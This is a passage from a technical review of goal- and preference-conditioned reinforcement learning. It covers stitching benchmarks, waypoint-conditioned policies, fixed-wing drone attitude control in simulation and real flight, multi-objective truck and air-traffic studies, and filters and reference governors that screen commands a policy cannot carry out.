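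In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) instead give the policy the estimated probability of reaching the target as an added input. During use, the policy receives the highest probability that the data supports and picks the matching action. The researchers report better stitching than with relabelling across episodes. In their five-state example, they give the correct first action a one-half probability of reaching the target. That figure is for the averaged policy, but the action never led to the target within a single episode, so the estimator has to generalise to arrive at one half.

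### Do the episodes have to cross?

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that recorded paths rarely meet in realistic tasks. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does. They therefore distinguish two kinds of stitching. In exact stitching, the data contains one path from the start to a waypoint and another from that same waypoint to the target. In generalised stitching, the first path ends at one waypoint and the second begins at a different one, so the network has to generalise between the two waypoints.

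Exact and generalised stitching were both tested in a simulated grid where an agent picks up boxes and puts them down at commanded positions. In the Quarters test, which measures exact stitching, the agent trains on moving all the boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighbouring quarter, and is then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite one. In the Few-to-Many test, which measures generalised stitching, some boxes are already in place at the start of every training episode, but in the test the agent has to move them all.

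A test is closed if the agent can solve it without leaving the states that occurred in training, so that only the pairing of state and target is new. It is open if an efficient solution is likely to pass through new states. Few-to-Many is closed because the target arrangement is part of the command and every arrangement of boxes can occur in training. Quarters becomes open with several boxes, because taking one box all the way to the opposite quarter while leaving the others behind creates an arrangement that never occurred in training.

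The share of possible arrangements that training covers falls quickly as boxes are added. If every training arrangement keeps the boxes within two neighbouring quarters of the 6 × 6 grid, training covers every possible position of one box, but only 74% of the arrangements of two boxes, 41% of those of three, and 20% of those of four.

In the Quarters test with one box, a deep Q-network (DQN), which is a temporal-difference method, was almost perfect on both the trained and the new task. Its success on the new task fell as boxes were added, reaching 0% with four. Two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the new task than on the trained one even with one box, when every arrangement was familiar. Temporal-difference learning therefore still has the advantage in exact stitching, at least until new states become common.

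The Monte Carlo methods did better in Few-to-Many. Contrastive learning still performed well when it had to move four boxes after training that required only three. When training required two boxes and the test three, most methods of both types lost little performance. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues think explored too little. Relabelling may explain part of the success, since an exploring agent sometimes moves every box, and relabelling that attempt with its result would produce an example much like the test task.

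The researchers then replaced the critic's two layers of 256 units with eight layers of 1,024, giving it roughly a hundred times as many weights. This narrowed the gap between trained and new tasks for both types of method, and made more difference than which type was used. They tested the larger critics only in Few-to-Many, so it is unclear whether a larger critic would have fixed DQN's poor results with four boxes in Quarters.

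This finding may differ from the failure of a larger Decision Transformer in the mazes because the networks were trained differently. The Decision Transformer learned to imitate actions from a fixed set of recordings, whereas these critics learned to estimate values from 500 million steps of experience collected during training. A larger network may help a critic estimate how close an unfamiliar pairing is to success without helping a network trained to imitate, which has no example of that pairing to copy. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

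### Stitching in mazes

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a set of simulated tasks for policies that learn only from recordings. Several of its mazes come in two versions, one with recordings of long trips and one in which each recorded trip covers at most four cells of the maze. In the second version, a test trip may require joining up to eight recorded trips. Each score is the average success rate over five pairs of start and target.

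The table gives launch scores for a four-legged robot. The hierarchical method uses one part of the policy to choose a nearby subgoal and another to reach it. The distance-based method estimates travel times and requires that the estimate for going from A to C never exceed the estimate for going through B (the triangle inequality).

| Maze and recordings | Imitation | Contrastive | Distance-based | Hierarchical |
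|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, long trips | 29% | 95% | 88% | 96% |
| Medium, short trips | 45% | 53% | 59% | 94% |
| Large, long trips | 24% | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Large, short trips | 3% | 11% | 18% | 67% |
| Giant, long trips | 0% | 16% | 14% | 65% |
| Giant, short trips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

In the medium maze, the contrastive and hierarchical methods perform almost equally well when trained on long trips. With short trips, the contrastive method's score falls by 42 percentage points and the hierarchical method's by only 2. In the giant maze, even the hierarchical method almost always fails. The best method also depends on what is being controlled. With a simple moving point instead of a robot, the distance-based method trained on short trips scored 84% in the large maze and 50% in the giant one, while no other method scored above 31% in the large maze or above 0% in the giant one.

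That success contrasts with another result from the box-moving grid, where enforcing the triangle inequality lowered performance. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the extra structure was unnecessary because every move in the grid takes as long in reverse. But travel times for a point moving through a maze are also nearly the same in both directions, and the distance-based method did very well there. The two studies used different algorithms, which may matter more than symmetry.

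These baseline scores date from 2024 and don't show the limit of current methods. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) and *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are among the papers that have since tested new methods on the same benchmark. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports a score for each trip, showing large differences that an average would hide. In the large maze with the moving point, one method succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on two of the five trips, but 0% and 3% on two others. Each of the 13 methods compared scored 17% or lower on at least one of the five trips. On one trip through the large maze with a humanoid robot, the best score was 9%.

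Chance events add another difficulty. Some OGBench mazes contain teleporters that send the robot to a random exit, one of which is a dead end. A method that joins the luckiest parts of different recordings may choose a route that usually fails. Park and colleagues found that methods relying only on state values struggled more in these mazes, probably because they were too optimistic about lucky outcomes. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method designed for recordings with such randomness. A flight planner using old recordings could similarly choose a route that was fast only because of a tailwind.

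### Several demands in one command

Some OGBench tasks also specify several things in one command. In the cube tasks, the recordings show a robot arm moving randomly chosen cubes to random places, and the test command specifies where every cube should go. With exact positions as input, the best score at launch was 68% for one cube, 40% for two, 4% for three and 0% for four. In the puzzle tasks, the arm must produce a commanded pattern by pressing buttons that change their own colour and their neighbours'. The best score was 95% on a 3 × 3 board, which has 512 patterns, and 12% on a 4 × 6 board, which has about 17 million.

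The arm can move one cube and then another, but an aircraft has to climb and turn at the same time. The following figures illustrate the difference for a drone flying at 22 metres per second, assuming that its drag in straight, level flight is a tenth of its weight and that half of this drag comes from producing lift.

| Manoeuvre | Thrust needed, as a share of weight |
|---|---|
| Straight and level | 0.10 |
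| Level turn with 45° of bank | 0.15 |
| Straight climb at 8° | 0.24 |
| Climb at 8° with 45° of bank | 0.29 |

If the motor's maximum thrust is 0.26 of the weight, the drone can climb and turn separately but can't sustain both together. Training a policy on each separately never requires it to sacrifice one for the other. A stronger motor makes the combination possible, but the controls still interact. At 45° of bank, only about 71% of any extra lift acts upwards, and the sideways part tightens the turn. The elevator movement that starts a straight climb therefore has a different effect in a turn.

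Training that varies only one of speed, climb angle and azimuth at a time from a standard setting covers just 51 of the 3,751 commands in the coarse VVC-Gym grid, or 1.4%. Drawing all three independently gives every combination some chance of appearing, including those that require a climbing turn.

A command can also combine a target with a weighting, such as "fly to this waypoint, weighting fuel 0.7 and time 0.3". The policy then takes both the target g and the weighting w as inputs, π(a|s,g,w). None of the stitching tests by Ghugare and colleagues, Bortkiewicz and colleagues or Park and colleagues varies a target and a weighting together, so their scores don't measure performance on such commands.

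The weighting can change how hard a target is to reach. At a 45° bank, the drone's turning circle is about 66 metres across at 18 metres per second and 138 metres across at 26. The drone can therefore reach a waypoint 100 metres directly to one side in a single turn at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the waypoint lies inside the turning circle. When the weighting favours time, the drone should usually fly fast, but slowing down may get it to this waypoint sooner. A policy trained on time-heavy weightings only with distant waypoints wouldn't have had to learn this.

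In principle, a training program could relabel both the target and the weighting of a recorded step. Engineers could then test generalisation by withholding a block of target-weighting pairs, such as nearby waypoints with time weights above 0.7. The policy would still train on each of those waypoints and weights, but in other pairs. If it did well on the trained pairs and badly on the withheld ones, the unfamiliar combinations would be the likely cause of the poor performance.

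### Longer journeys from short ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) use the term horizon generalisation for success on distant targets after training only on nearby ones. They link it to planning invariance, meaning the policy takes the same action for a distant target as for a waypoint on the best route there.

Suppose the drone reliably reaches any target within 1 km, and a new target is 2 km away. If the policy is planning-invariant, it initially flies as if its target were the midpoint, which it can reach. As the drone advances, the waypoint moves forward too, until the final target is within 1 km. The same reasoning extends the range from 2 km to 4 km, and so on.

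This argument holds only if the policy can handle every state it passes through, and small failure rates compound. If each leg succeeds 98% of the time independently of the others, a twelve-leg search pattern succeeds only 78% of the time. The waypoints must also describe enough of the state. If a waypoint is only a position, reaching it doesn't guarantee that the drone is ready for the next leg.

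### Arriving ready for the next waypoint

Suppose the drone flies at 22 metres per second and can bank at most 45°, and its second waypoint is 60 metres east of the first. If it crosses the first waypoint heading east, it reaches the second in about 3 seconds. If it crosses heading north, the second waypoint lies inside its turning circle, so it has to fly on and loop back, which takes about 12 seconds. If a wall or hill is in the way, it may not get there at all.

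A policy trained only to reach the next waypoint gets no reward for arriving on a heading that suits the waypoint after it. Suppose it can reach the first waypoint in 4 seconds and arrive heading north, or in 5 seconds and arrive heading east. At ten steps per second with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 on arrival is worth 0.67 for the northbound approach and 0.61 for the eastbound one, so the policy arrives heading north. If reaching the second waypoint also earns 1, the total is 0.87 for north and 1.07 for east, so heading east is better. But the policy can learn to choose correctly only if it receives both waypoints, since another chain might continue north.

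Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *A tale of two goals*, trained policies that receive the next two waypoints and earn a reward for each one they reach. They used SAC with relabelling, adapted so that both waypoints can change. When relabelling replaces the next waypoint with one the machine has just reached, the program also has to update which waypoint comes next. Otherwise the policy would learn from a sequence that could never occur.

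They compared this with policies that received only the next waypoint or only the final target. An expert planner supplied suitable waypoints. The results are averages over 50 training runs.

| Task | Next two waypoints | Next waypoint only | Final target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a fixed speed in a corridor with side turnings | 100% | 20% | 86% |
| Ball in a winding maze | 100% | 98% | 2% |
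| Cart balancing a pole | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Walking humanoid | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The car is the closest of these to the drone, because it moves at a fixed speed and can only steer. When it was given only the next waypoint, it didn't line up for the turn after that waypoint and hit a wall. The humanoid often reached its first waypoint with too wide a step to keep walking.

The success rates don't show how well the policies moved between waypoints. In the maze, the ball that was given only its next waypoint almost always finished, but it went through the waypoints too fast, bounced off the walls and took 510 steps instead of 335. The cart instead slowed down before every waypoint as if it had to stop there, because its training rewarded staying at a target. An aircraft policy trained to hold each commanded heading might similarly level its wings at every intermediate heading in a long turn.

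Looking further ahead made learning harder. The humanoid's success fell from 46% to 18% when it received the next and third waypoints, and to zero when it received the next waypoint and the final target. In the car task, Serris and colleagues found that value estimates became less accurate as the second input moved further ahead, so the policy probably gained little from the more distant information. These versions also left out the waypoints in between, so the results don't show how a policy would do if it received three or four consecutive waypoints.

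A policy that receives two waypoints at a time may be able to follow a chain longer than any in its training, because each new pair looks like one it has practised. It must still reach every waypoint in a state from which it has practised the next pair. Two waypoints may also be too few for an aircraft that needs a long distance to slow down or lose height. If a drone has to be 500 metres lower by the fifth waypoint and the legs are short, it may need to start descending before that waypoint becomes one of its two inputs.

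## What has been shown on aircraft and other machines?

A learned policy has followed changing commands on a real aircraft, but only simple ones for roll and pitch angle. The researchers did not test it in flight on angles they had deliberately kept out of training. The evidence for preference weightings is weaker. The main aviation study is simulated and doesn't use a conditioned network, so the closest evidence on trading fuel against time comes from a simulated truck.

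### Roll and pitch commands in real flight

In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), Bøhn, Coates and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and then flew it on a Skywalker X8, a 3.8 kg flying wing that cruises at 18 metres per second. The command is a pair of reference angles for roll and pitch. The policy moves the two control surfaces directly, while a pilot or a conventional autopilot handles the throttle.

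During training, a new pair of references was drawn every three seconds, with roll between −60° and 60° and pitch between −25° and 20°. The policy received a reward for each angle within 3° of its reference, and a small additional reward for not rotating too fast. It was trained using SAC with relabelling. The network's input consists of the actual angle, the error between that angle and the reference, and a slowly decaying sum of past errors, all for the last ten time steps. The reference is not included as a separate number.

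A controller trained for 10,000 steps, or about three minutes of simulated flight, could fly the real aircraft but couldn't follow the most aggressive manoeuvres. The three minutes exclude 100 seconds of random control movements that filled the memory beforehand. Performance levelled off after about 40,000 steps, or 13 minutes of simulated flight, which took 16 minutes to compute on a desktop processor.

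Training also covered few commands. With a new pair of references every 150 steps, 40,000 steps contain only about 267 pairs, and 10,000 steps contain about 67. Spread over a range of 120° by 45°, 267 pairs are roughly 4.5° apart, and 67 pairs are about 9° apart. Relabelling fills some of the gaps with attitudes that the aircraft happened to reach. Even so, nearly every reference in the real flights must have differed at least slightly from those used in training, so the flights are evidence of interpolation across gaps of a few degrees. They provide no evidence about larger gaps or about angles beyond 60°.

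The flights took place over two days in September 2021 at an airfield in Norway. On some flights, a pilot set the references by hand. On others, the guidance system of ArduPlane, an open-source autopilot, calculated the references needed to circle and then follow a rectangular pattern of waypoints. The system could command at most 55° of roll, which is within the trained range, but its references changed continuously, whereas those in training stayed fixed for three seconds at a time. A program commanded a preset series of steps in roll and pitch for a comparison with ArduPlane's own attitude controller. This is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which sets the controls from the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

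The learned policy tracked the pilot's references closely and responded to the steps about as well as the PID controller did. Its control signals were 2% rougher than the PID controller's in the roll steps and 44% rougher in the pitch steps. The two controllers weren't tested under quite the same conditions, because the aircraft was damaged after the PID flights (the learned policy was not in control at the time) and flew the policy's steps with a new wing and some duct tape. The mean wind that day was 12.5 metres per second, or about 70% of the aircraft's cruise speed.

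The main weakness was a steady-state error, meaning that the aircraft consistently settled to one side of the commanded angle. Bøhn and colleagues tried several changes to the controller and its training, but none removed the error entirely. Adding an estimate of the error to the reference did work. For example, if a command of 30° produces 27°, the operator commands 33°. ArduPlane's guidance system made a similar correction automatically, because it kept adjusting the references until the aircraft was on course. Near the edge of the trained range, however, the correction can require a command outside that range. With the same 3° error, the operator would have to command 61° to get 58° of roll.

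The error did not appear in this form in the simulator, and the other faults also came from differences between the simulator and the aircraft. The aircraft rolled more slowly to the left than to the right because the simulated propeller torque was too high. The first controllers oscillated so badly that the researchers had to halve the controllers' outputs to keep the aircraft in the air. The researchers largely fixed this by training with a 100-millisecond delay between the policy's output and the movement of the controls, although they believed the true delay was far shorter. All of these problems came from a change in environment and occurred with familiar commands.

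Bøhn and colleagues also measured how strongly the policy responds to its command. The ailerons and elevator in their measurements are combinations of the aircraft's two real control surfaces. Near level flight, a 1° change in the roll error moves the ailerons by about 1.3° under the policy and 1.6° under the PID controller. A 1° change in the pitch error moves the elevator by 3.3° under the policy and 1.1° under the PID controller. The policy therefore responds to its command, and its response flattens out for large errors, which keeps an extreme command from producing an unbounded output.

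Training also penalised large differences in output between nearly identical inputs. Because the policy receives the command through the error, this discourages abrupt changes in output between neighbouring commands, like the failure at 30.1° by a policy that could turn 30°. The flight tests didn't try closely spaced commands to check for such failures.

### The same airframe in simulation

Before the flights, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues simulated the same aircraft in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019). The policy in that study also controlled the throttle, so each command set an airspeed (12 to 30 metres per second) as well as a roll angle (−60° to 60°) and a pitch angle (−30° to 30°). Training took about two million steps, or 5.6 hours of simulated flight, with no wind and one fixed command per episode.

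The test references came from the same ranges as the training references. Each test flight started 20° to 30° away from the commanded angles and 3 to 4 metres per second away from the commanded speed. A flight succeeded if the aircraft stayed within 5° of both angles and 2 metres per second of the speed for one second. The table gives success rates over 100 flights in each kind of weather.

| Steady wind and turbulence | Learned policy | PID controller |
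|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 7 m/s, light | 100% | 99% |
| 15 m/s, moderate | 98% | 87% |
| 23 m/s, severe | 92% | 86% |

Only the difference in moderate turbulence is too large to be easily explained by chance. The learned policy reached its roll and pitch targets on every flight and failed only on airspeed. The airspeed test was fairly lenient, because an aircraft that starts 3 metres per second from its target needs to change its speed by only 1 metre per second to be within tolerance.

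The PID controller overshot less than the learned policy, with an average roll overshoot in calm air of 4% against 21%. It also moved the controls less than half as much in calm air, but this advantage disappeared in severe turbulence. Its designers tuned it by hand, without wind, so better tuning might have improved its results.

Every test reference came from the trained ranges, so only the weather and, in separate demonstrations, the timing of the references were new. Bøhn and colleagues showed the policy following a series of changing references in wind of 20 metres per second, although each training episode had contained only one reference. This is useful for an operator who changes commands in flight, but they plotted only a few runs and gave no success rate.

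The simulated policy also had little steady-state error, even though its inputs did not include accumulated error. The later policy did receive accumulated error as an input, but still settled off target in real flight. Simulator results can therefore overstate how accurately a policy will meet even a familiar command.

### Conditioning on a failure instead of a command

A policy can take an extra input that describes what the machine can do. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) simulated a small aircraft whose left aileron, right aileron or rudder could jam. The policy receives two numbers for each of these surfaces, one for whether it has jammed and one for the position in which it is stuck, as a fraction of its full travel. On a real aircraft, sensors would supply these numbers. The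 operator's command is a separate input, given as a path to follow.

The paths consisted of straight segments and turns with radii of 50 or about 83 metres, in level, climbing and descending versions. The generalisation tests varied the failures but not the paths. They are still relevant because they compare ways of feeding an extra input into a network, and a command must also be fed in.

The simplest way is to append the six numbers to the other inputs, as most goal-conditioned policies do with their target. The alternative is a hypernetwork, a second network that reads the six numbers and adjusts the first one. In the version called FiLM, it scales and shifts the signal at each hidden unit:

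output = tanh[ scale × (Wh + b) + shift ]

Here h is the previous layer's output, and W and b are the ordinary weights and biases. When a rudder jams, the network can strengthen some units and suppress others, so the same network behaves almost like a different controller. A version called LoRA instead makes limited changes to W, and a number called the rank sets how varied those changes can be.

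In training, a surface could jam at 0, 25% or 50% of its travel in either direction. The tests added the halfway positions, 12.5% and 37.5%. Errors were fairly uniform across all the positions, so each type of network handled the intermediate values. A harder test made the jammed surface jump between positions for up to ten seconds, which had not happened in training. The centre of this movement was at most 50% from neutral, but the surface could move a further 20%, so some positions were also beyond the trained range. The table shows how far the aircraft strayed from its path when the rudder failed.

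| How the network receives the failure | Fixed failure: average peak error | Fixed failure: worst case | Changing failure: average peak error | Changing failure: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inputs | 11.6 m | 36.8 m | 79.4 m | 159.9 m |
| Hypernetwork, FiLM | 9.6 m | 21.3 m | 18.7 m | 26.7 m |
| Hypernetwork, LoRA (rank 64) | 9.7 m | 21.6 m | 20.1 m | 29.9 m |

The three designs appear to perform similarly on failures close to those in training. On the changing failures, the network with extra inputs has an average peak error about four times that of the others.

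These are the best policies of each type, and the hypernetworks were sensitive to design choices. The FiLM version in the table also uses a hypernetwork in its critic. Without the critic's hypernetwork, its average peak error on changing failures was 43.7 metres. LoRA improved steadily as the rank rose from 8 to 64, except that a policy with rank 48 strayed by more than 150 metres. Marquis and Farhood found that LoRA policies did better when their hypernetworks had a tighter limit on how sharply the output can change with the input.

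A hypernetwork for commands would be reasonable to try, but these results don't show that it would help. A jammed rudder changes what every control movement does and may require a quite different way of flying, while a command to speed up from 22 to 23 metres per second usually requires a small adjustment. Marquis and Farhood have not yet flown any of these policies and plan to do flight tests next.

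### A separate network for each weighting

Preference-conditioned policies have been used on at least one physical robot. In AMOR (2025), Alegre and colleagues trained a single policy that takes reward weights as input, then tuned the weights on the robot after training. This is practical even if the policy responds imperfectly to the weights, because engineers can watch the robot and keep adjusting them until they like the result. An operator who enters weights before a flight, however, needs them to work the first time.

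In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM via A Unified Reinforcement Learning*, Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied weightings for urban air mobility, the use of small electric aircraft to carry people and goods across a city. They simulated 136 aircraft on a network of routes over South Austin, Texas. Each aircraft can climb, descend or stay level, with five altitudes available from 1,000 to 3,000 feet. Flying higher makes less noise on the ground, but each extra 500 feet adds about 5% to the energy for the trip. Using several altitudes keeps the aircraft apart.

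The reward is a weighted sum of noise, energy and separation, as in a preference-conditioned policy, but the network does not take the weights as input. The researchers trained a separate policy for each weighting they tried, each for 10,000 updates, so they have no policy for the weightings in between.

They also kept one of the three weights at zero in every experiment, so the study contains no policy that balances all three objectives. In steps of 0.05, there are 231 ways to divide the weight among the objectives, and only 60 of them have at least one zero. An operator also could not easily combine the existing policies by generalised policy improvement, because each critic predicts only the weighted total.

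With most of the weight on separation, the aircraft spread out across the altitudes. With a little weight on noise, they flew high and came down to avoid conflicts. At separation weights of 0.8 or below, they stayed at 3,000 feet even when conflicts persisted. When the trade-off was between noise and energy, each policy tended to settle on a single altitude. A single conditioned policy would have to reproduce these fairly sharp changes at the right weights. If it smoothed over them, it could send aircraft to the wrong altitude.

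The only new conditions Murthy and colleagues tested were traffic patterns, and they tested only policies with all the weight on separation. After training on one pattern, aircraft came within 150 metres of each other an average of 0.68 times per run on that pattern and 0.94 times on patterns they had not seen. The gap disappeared after training on ten or more patterns.

A simple rule that gives each stream of traffic a turn at every intersection, while other aircraft wait, did better on safety. By design, it had no losses of separation, whereas a learned policy with weights of 0.95 on separation and 0.05 on noise averaged 4.3 per run. The average trip was longer under the rule, at 635 seconds instead of 585, because aircraft had to stop in mid-air. If an objective must always be met, as separation must in air traffic, even a very high weight on it may not be enough.

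### Time against energy in a heavy truck

Among these studies, the closest match to the airline's cost index is on the road. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained one policy that takes weights on safety, time and energy. It drives a simulated articulated truck along a three-lane motorway. It can raise or lower its desired speed by 1 metre per second, choose a following gap of one, two or three seconds, change lanes, or leave things as they are. Conventional controllers carry out these decisions, and a fixed rule blocks lane changes when the gaps are too small. (He and Lv had already conditioned a driving policy on energy and travel efficiency in 2023, in research that mainly considered passenger cars.)

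The rewards are all in euros, which avoids the problem with units that affects the cost index. Time is valued at the driver's pay and energy at the price of electricity. The safety reward is the revenue from completing the journey, minus the cost of any collision. With equal weights on time and energy, the policy should minimise their total cost. If drivers' pay doubled, the operator could double the weight on time relative to energy, just as an airline would double its cost index.

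The network processes the weights and the traffic separately and combines the results element by element, so the weights can strengthen or suppress parts of the signal, much as in FiLM. It then scores every action on each objective and takes a weighted sum of the scores. The training program picks the corner weight with the most room for improvement, as Alegre and colleagues' algorithms do. Half of the training uses that weight and half uses weightings from earlier rounds. Pathare and colleagues estimate the room for improvement from the policy's action probabilities instead of from values. They call this a heuristic, and the guarantees for generalised policy improvement don't cover it.

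They tested the trained policies at 500 evenly spaced weightings, with five trips each, on an empty road and in medium and heavy traffic. Training concentrated on corner weights, so many of the 500 were probably absent from training. The paper doesn't report results for these separately, so it's unclear whether the policies did worse on them.

The fronts show a clear trade-off between driver cost and energy cost, but they leave out every weighting that led to a collision. This makes sense because a truck that crashes early has used little time or energy, so its costs would appear low. But an operator can't tell from the fronts which weightings are dangerous. Like hypervolume, the fronts also don't show whether each outcome came from the right weighting.

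Comparing the policies' costs with calculated ones provides a firmer check. At a constant speed, the truck is cheapest to drive at 24.04 metres per second, and a 3 km trip costs €3.68. On the empty road, the policies that always completed the trip had costs close to those calculated for their speeds. The best policy cost €0.0012 per metre in all three levels of traffic, which equals the calculated minimum when rounded to the same precision. This confirms that the policy can find the cheapest way to drive for at least one weighting.

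Some weightings made the truck so slow on the empty road that it ran out of time before arriving. Friedman and Fontaine's vehicle failed similarly when time had no weight. The truck's reward for arriving is part of the safety entry, so lowering the weight on safety also makes finishing the journey less important. An operator who thinks of that weight as a setting for caution might not expect this.

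### Five style weights on a simulated humanoid

*One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether raising one weight also disturbs the other objectives, which the truck study doesn't. It does so in two simulation systems for humanoid robots. A fixed part of the reward covers the task, which is to walk in a given direction at a given speed. The command consists of five weights for style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. Because the task's weight is fixed, no command can remove the reward for walking, which guards against the truck's problem of not arriving.

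In every version, the network takes the weights as an input. The study compares versions that combine the separate objectives into one signal at different points in training. Reward-level training adds up the weighted rewards straight away. Advantage-level training adds up the weighted advantages instead, like the version of PPO that de las Heras Molins and colleagues used. Loss-level training combines the objectives only after PPO has applied its limit on how far a single update can change the policy.

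The last two can produce different policy updates. Suppose PPO stops encouraging an action once its probability has risen by 20%, and one action's probability has already risen by 30%. Its weighted advantages are +1.0 for smoothness and −0.8 for energy use. If these are added first, the total is +0.2, which would encourage the action, but its probability is already past the limit, so the update leaves it alone. If they are treated separately, the +1.0 has no effect because of the limit, but the −0.8 still counts, so the update makes the action less likely.

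Huang and colleagues raised one weight in steps and kept the others in proportion, which avoids false alarms with three or more objectives. They calculated how much the intended objective rose per unit of weight (the response) and how much the other objectives moved on average, up or down (the leakage). With evenly spaced steps, the response depends only on the two ends of the sweep, so a dip in the middle would not affect it. A separate score, the share of pairs of steps in the right order, helps detect such dips.

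| System and method | Response | Leakage | Pairs in the right order | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, reward-level | 0.45 | 0.29 | 85% | 0.76 |
| ProtoMotions, advantage-level | 0.23 | 0.11 | 81% | 0.41 |
| ProtoMotions, loss-level | 0.23 | 0.11 | 79% | 0.41 |
| MimicKit, reward-level | 0.51 | 0.40 | 92% | 0.87 |
| MimicKit, advantage-level | 0.49 | 0.35 | 94% | 0.87 |
| MimicKit, loss-level | 0.50 | 0.35 | 94% | 0.86 |

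In both systems, combining the objectives later reduced leakage. In ProtoMotions it also halved the response and nearly halved the task score, so those robots may have leaked less partly because they had learned less overall. A fourth method, which adjusts the updates when objectives conflict, gave results in ProtoMotions close to those of the two methods that combine objectives later. In MimicKit, leakage fell with almost no loss of performance. Huang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere.

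Even in MimicKit, the other objectives moved by about 70% as much as the intended one, on average. On an aircraft, turning up the weight on quietness might also change fuel burn substantially. Some of this coupling is unavoidable, since raising one weight lowers the others, and the objectives may conflict physically.

Apart from the sweeps, the researchers tested 50 weightings drawn from the training distribution, which favours weightings that put most weight on one or two objectives. They leave weightings outside that distribution, and real robots, to future work.

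### Which commands were new?

The table lists what each study varied between training and testing. For Marquis and Farhood, the command is the path, and the training and testing entries give the positions of the jammed surface.

| Study | Command | Training | Testing | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bøhn and colleagues, real flight | Roll and pitch | Roll ±60°, pitch −25° to 20° | Pilot's references, guidance with roll up to 55°, preset steps | Exact angles, timing, the real aircraft |
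| Bøhn and colleagues, simulation | Roll, pitch and airspeed | Roll ±60°, pitch ±30°, 12–30 m/s | Same ranges | Wind, turbulence, changes in flight |
| Marquis and Farhood, simulation | Path | Jammed at 0, ±25% or ±50% | Also ±12.5% and ±37.5%, and changing positions | Failures only |
| Murthy and colleagues, simulation | None (one network per weighting) | Fixed weighting | Same weighting | Traffic |
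| Pathare and colleagues, simulation | Safety, time and energy weights | Mainly corner weights | 500 evenly spaced weightings | Probably many weightings, not identified |
| Huang and colleagues, simulation | Five style weights | Random weightings | One-weight sweeps and 50 draws from the same distribution | Exact weightings only |

None of these studies tested the policy on a block of commands held out of training, either in flight or in simulation. VVC-Gym, the simulated velocity-control task, also draws its training and test targets from the same ranges.

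The X8 would be a good aircraft for such a test, because its policy takes only 16 minutes to train. Engineers could leave out of training every reference that combines more than 40° of roll with more than 10° of pitch, while keeping those that exceed only one of these limits. They would then command 50° of roll with 15° of pitch in flight. Relabelling would put the missing combinations back into the data whenever the simulated aircraft reached one, so the training program would have to discard those copies. The engineers would also need to fly a second policy, trained on the full range, on the same day. The steady-state error appeared even on familiar references, so without that comparison they couldn't tell how much of the error came from the new command.

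## How can a system catch commands its policy cannot carry out?

A policy network outputs an action even for an impossible command, so any warning has to come from other software. That software can screen the command, replace it with an easier one, or monitor the policy as it runs and take over. These methods all depend on predicting what the policy will do, which is hardest for new commands.

### Accepting only tested commands

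The simplest filter is a list of commands that the policy has carried out in tests. The list has to store combinations of values, for example by allowing climbs only at speeds up to 22 metres per second. Separate limits on speed and climb angle would let through an 8° climb at 26 metres per second, which the small drone's motor can't sustain.

A more flexible filter uses the results of a command sweep. It finds the grid points surrounding a new command and accepts the command only if the policy succeeded at all of them. A command with two components has four surrounding points, and one with five components has 32. The check takes almost no computation in flight, but it assumes a policy that succeeds at the surrounding points also succeeds between them. If an aircraft can turn 30° and 31° but not 30.1°, the filter would accept a 30.1° command and the aircraft would miss the commanded heading.

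The testing itself takes a long time. If a command sets speed, climb angle, heading, altitude and arrival time, and engineers test 20 values of each, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations. At 40 seconds per flight, flying each one once would take about four years. A simulator as fast as VVC-Gym would need a little over four days.

Those flights all start from the same state. Trying ten starting values each for airspeed, bank angle and climb angle multiplies the number of flights by 1,000, to 3.2 billion, which would take one workstation about 12 years to compute. Each combination would still get only one flight, which is too few to show how often gusts would cause a failure.

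Random testing requires far fewer tests but gives a weaker guarantee. If 299 randomly drawn commands all succeed, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. This holds for any number of components. But 1% of 3.2 million cells is 32,000, and the failing cells could all lie in a region that one operator uses every day.

Engineers can instead accept a smaller set of commands. Allowing five values for each component gives 3,125 commands, and testing them from the same 1,000 starting states takes about four days of simulation. However, the filter then rejects every command between those values, including many that the policy could fly, which loses much of the flexibility that made a single conditioned network attractive.

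### Moving the command to the nearest safe one

A reference governor is a program between the operator and the controller that changes a command only if carrying it out would break a limit. Control engineers developed the method for conventional controllers. If r is the requested command and x is the current state, the governor repeatedly solves

minimise |v − r|, subject to xₖ(x, v) staying within the limits for k = 0, 1, …, N

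Here xₖ is the predicted state k steps ahead if the command stays at v. The policy receives v instead of r.

For example, suppose the drone's speed must never drop below 17 metres per second, which leaves a margin above its stall speed of 14. When the policy slows the drone, the speed overshoots by 20% of the change before settling. From steady flight at speed u, a lower command v therefore reduces the speed to a minimum of u − 1.2(u − v).

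| Current speed | Requested speed | Lowest speed if the policy receives the request | What the governor sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m/s | 18 m/s | 17.2 m/s | 18 |
| 26 m/s | 18 m/s | 16.4 m/s | 18.5, then 18 once the speed settles |
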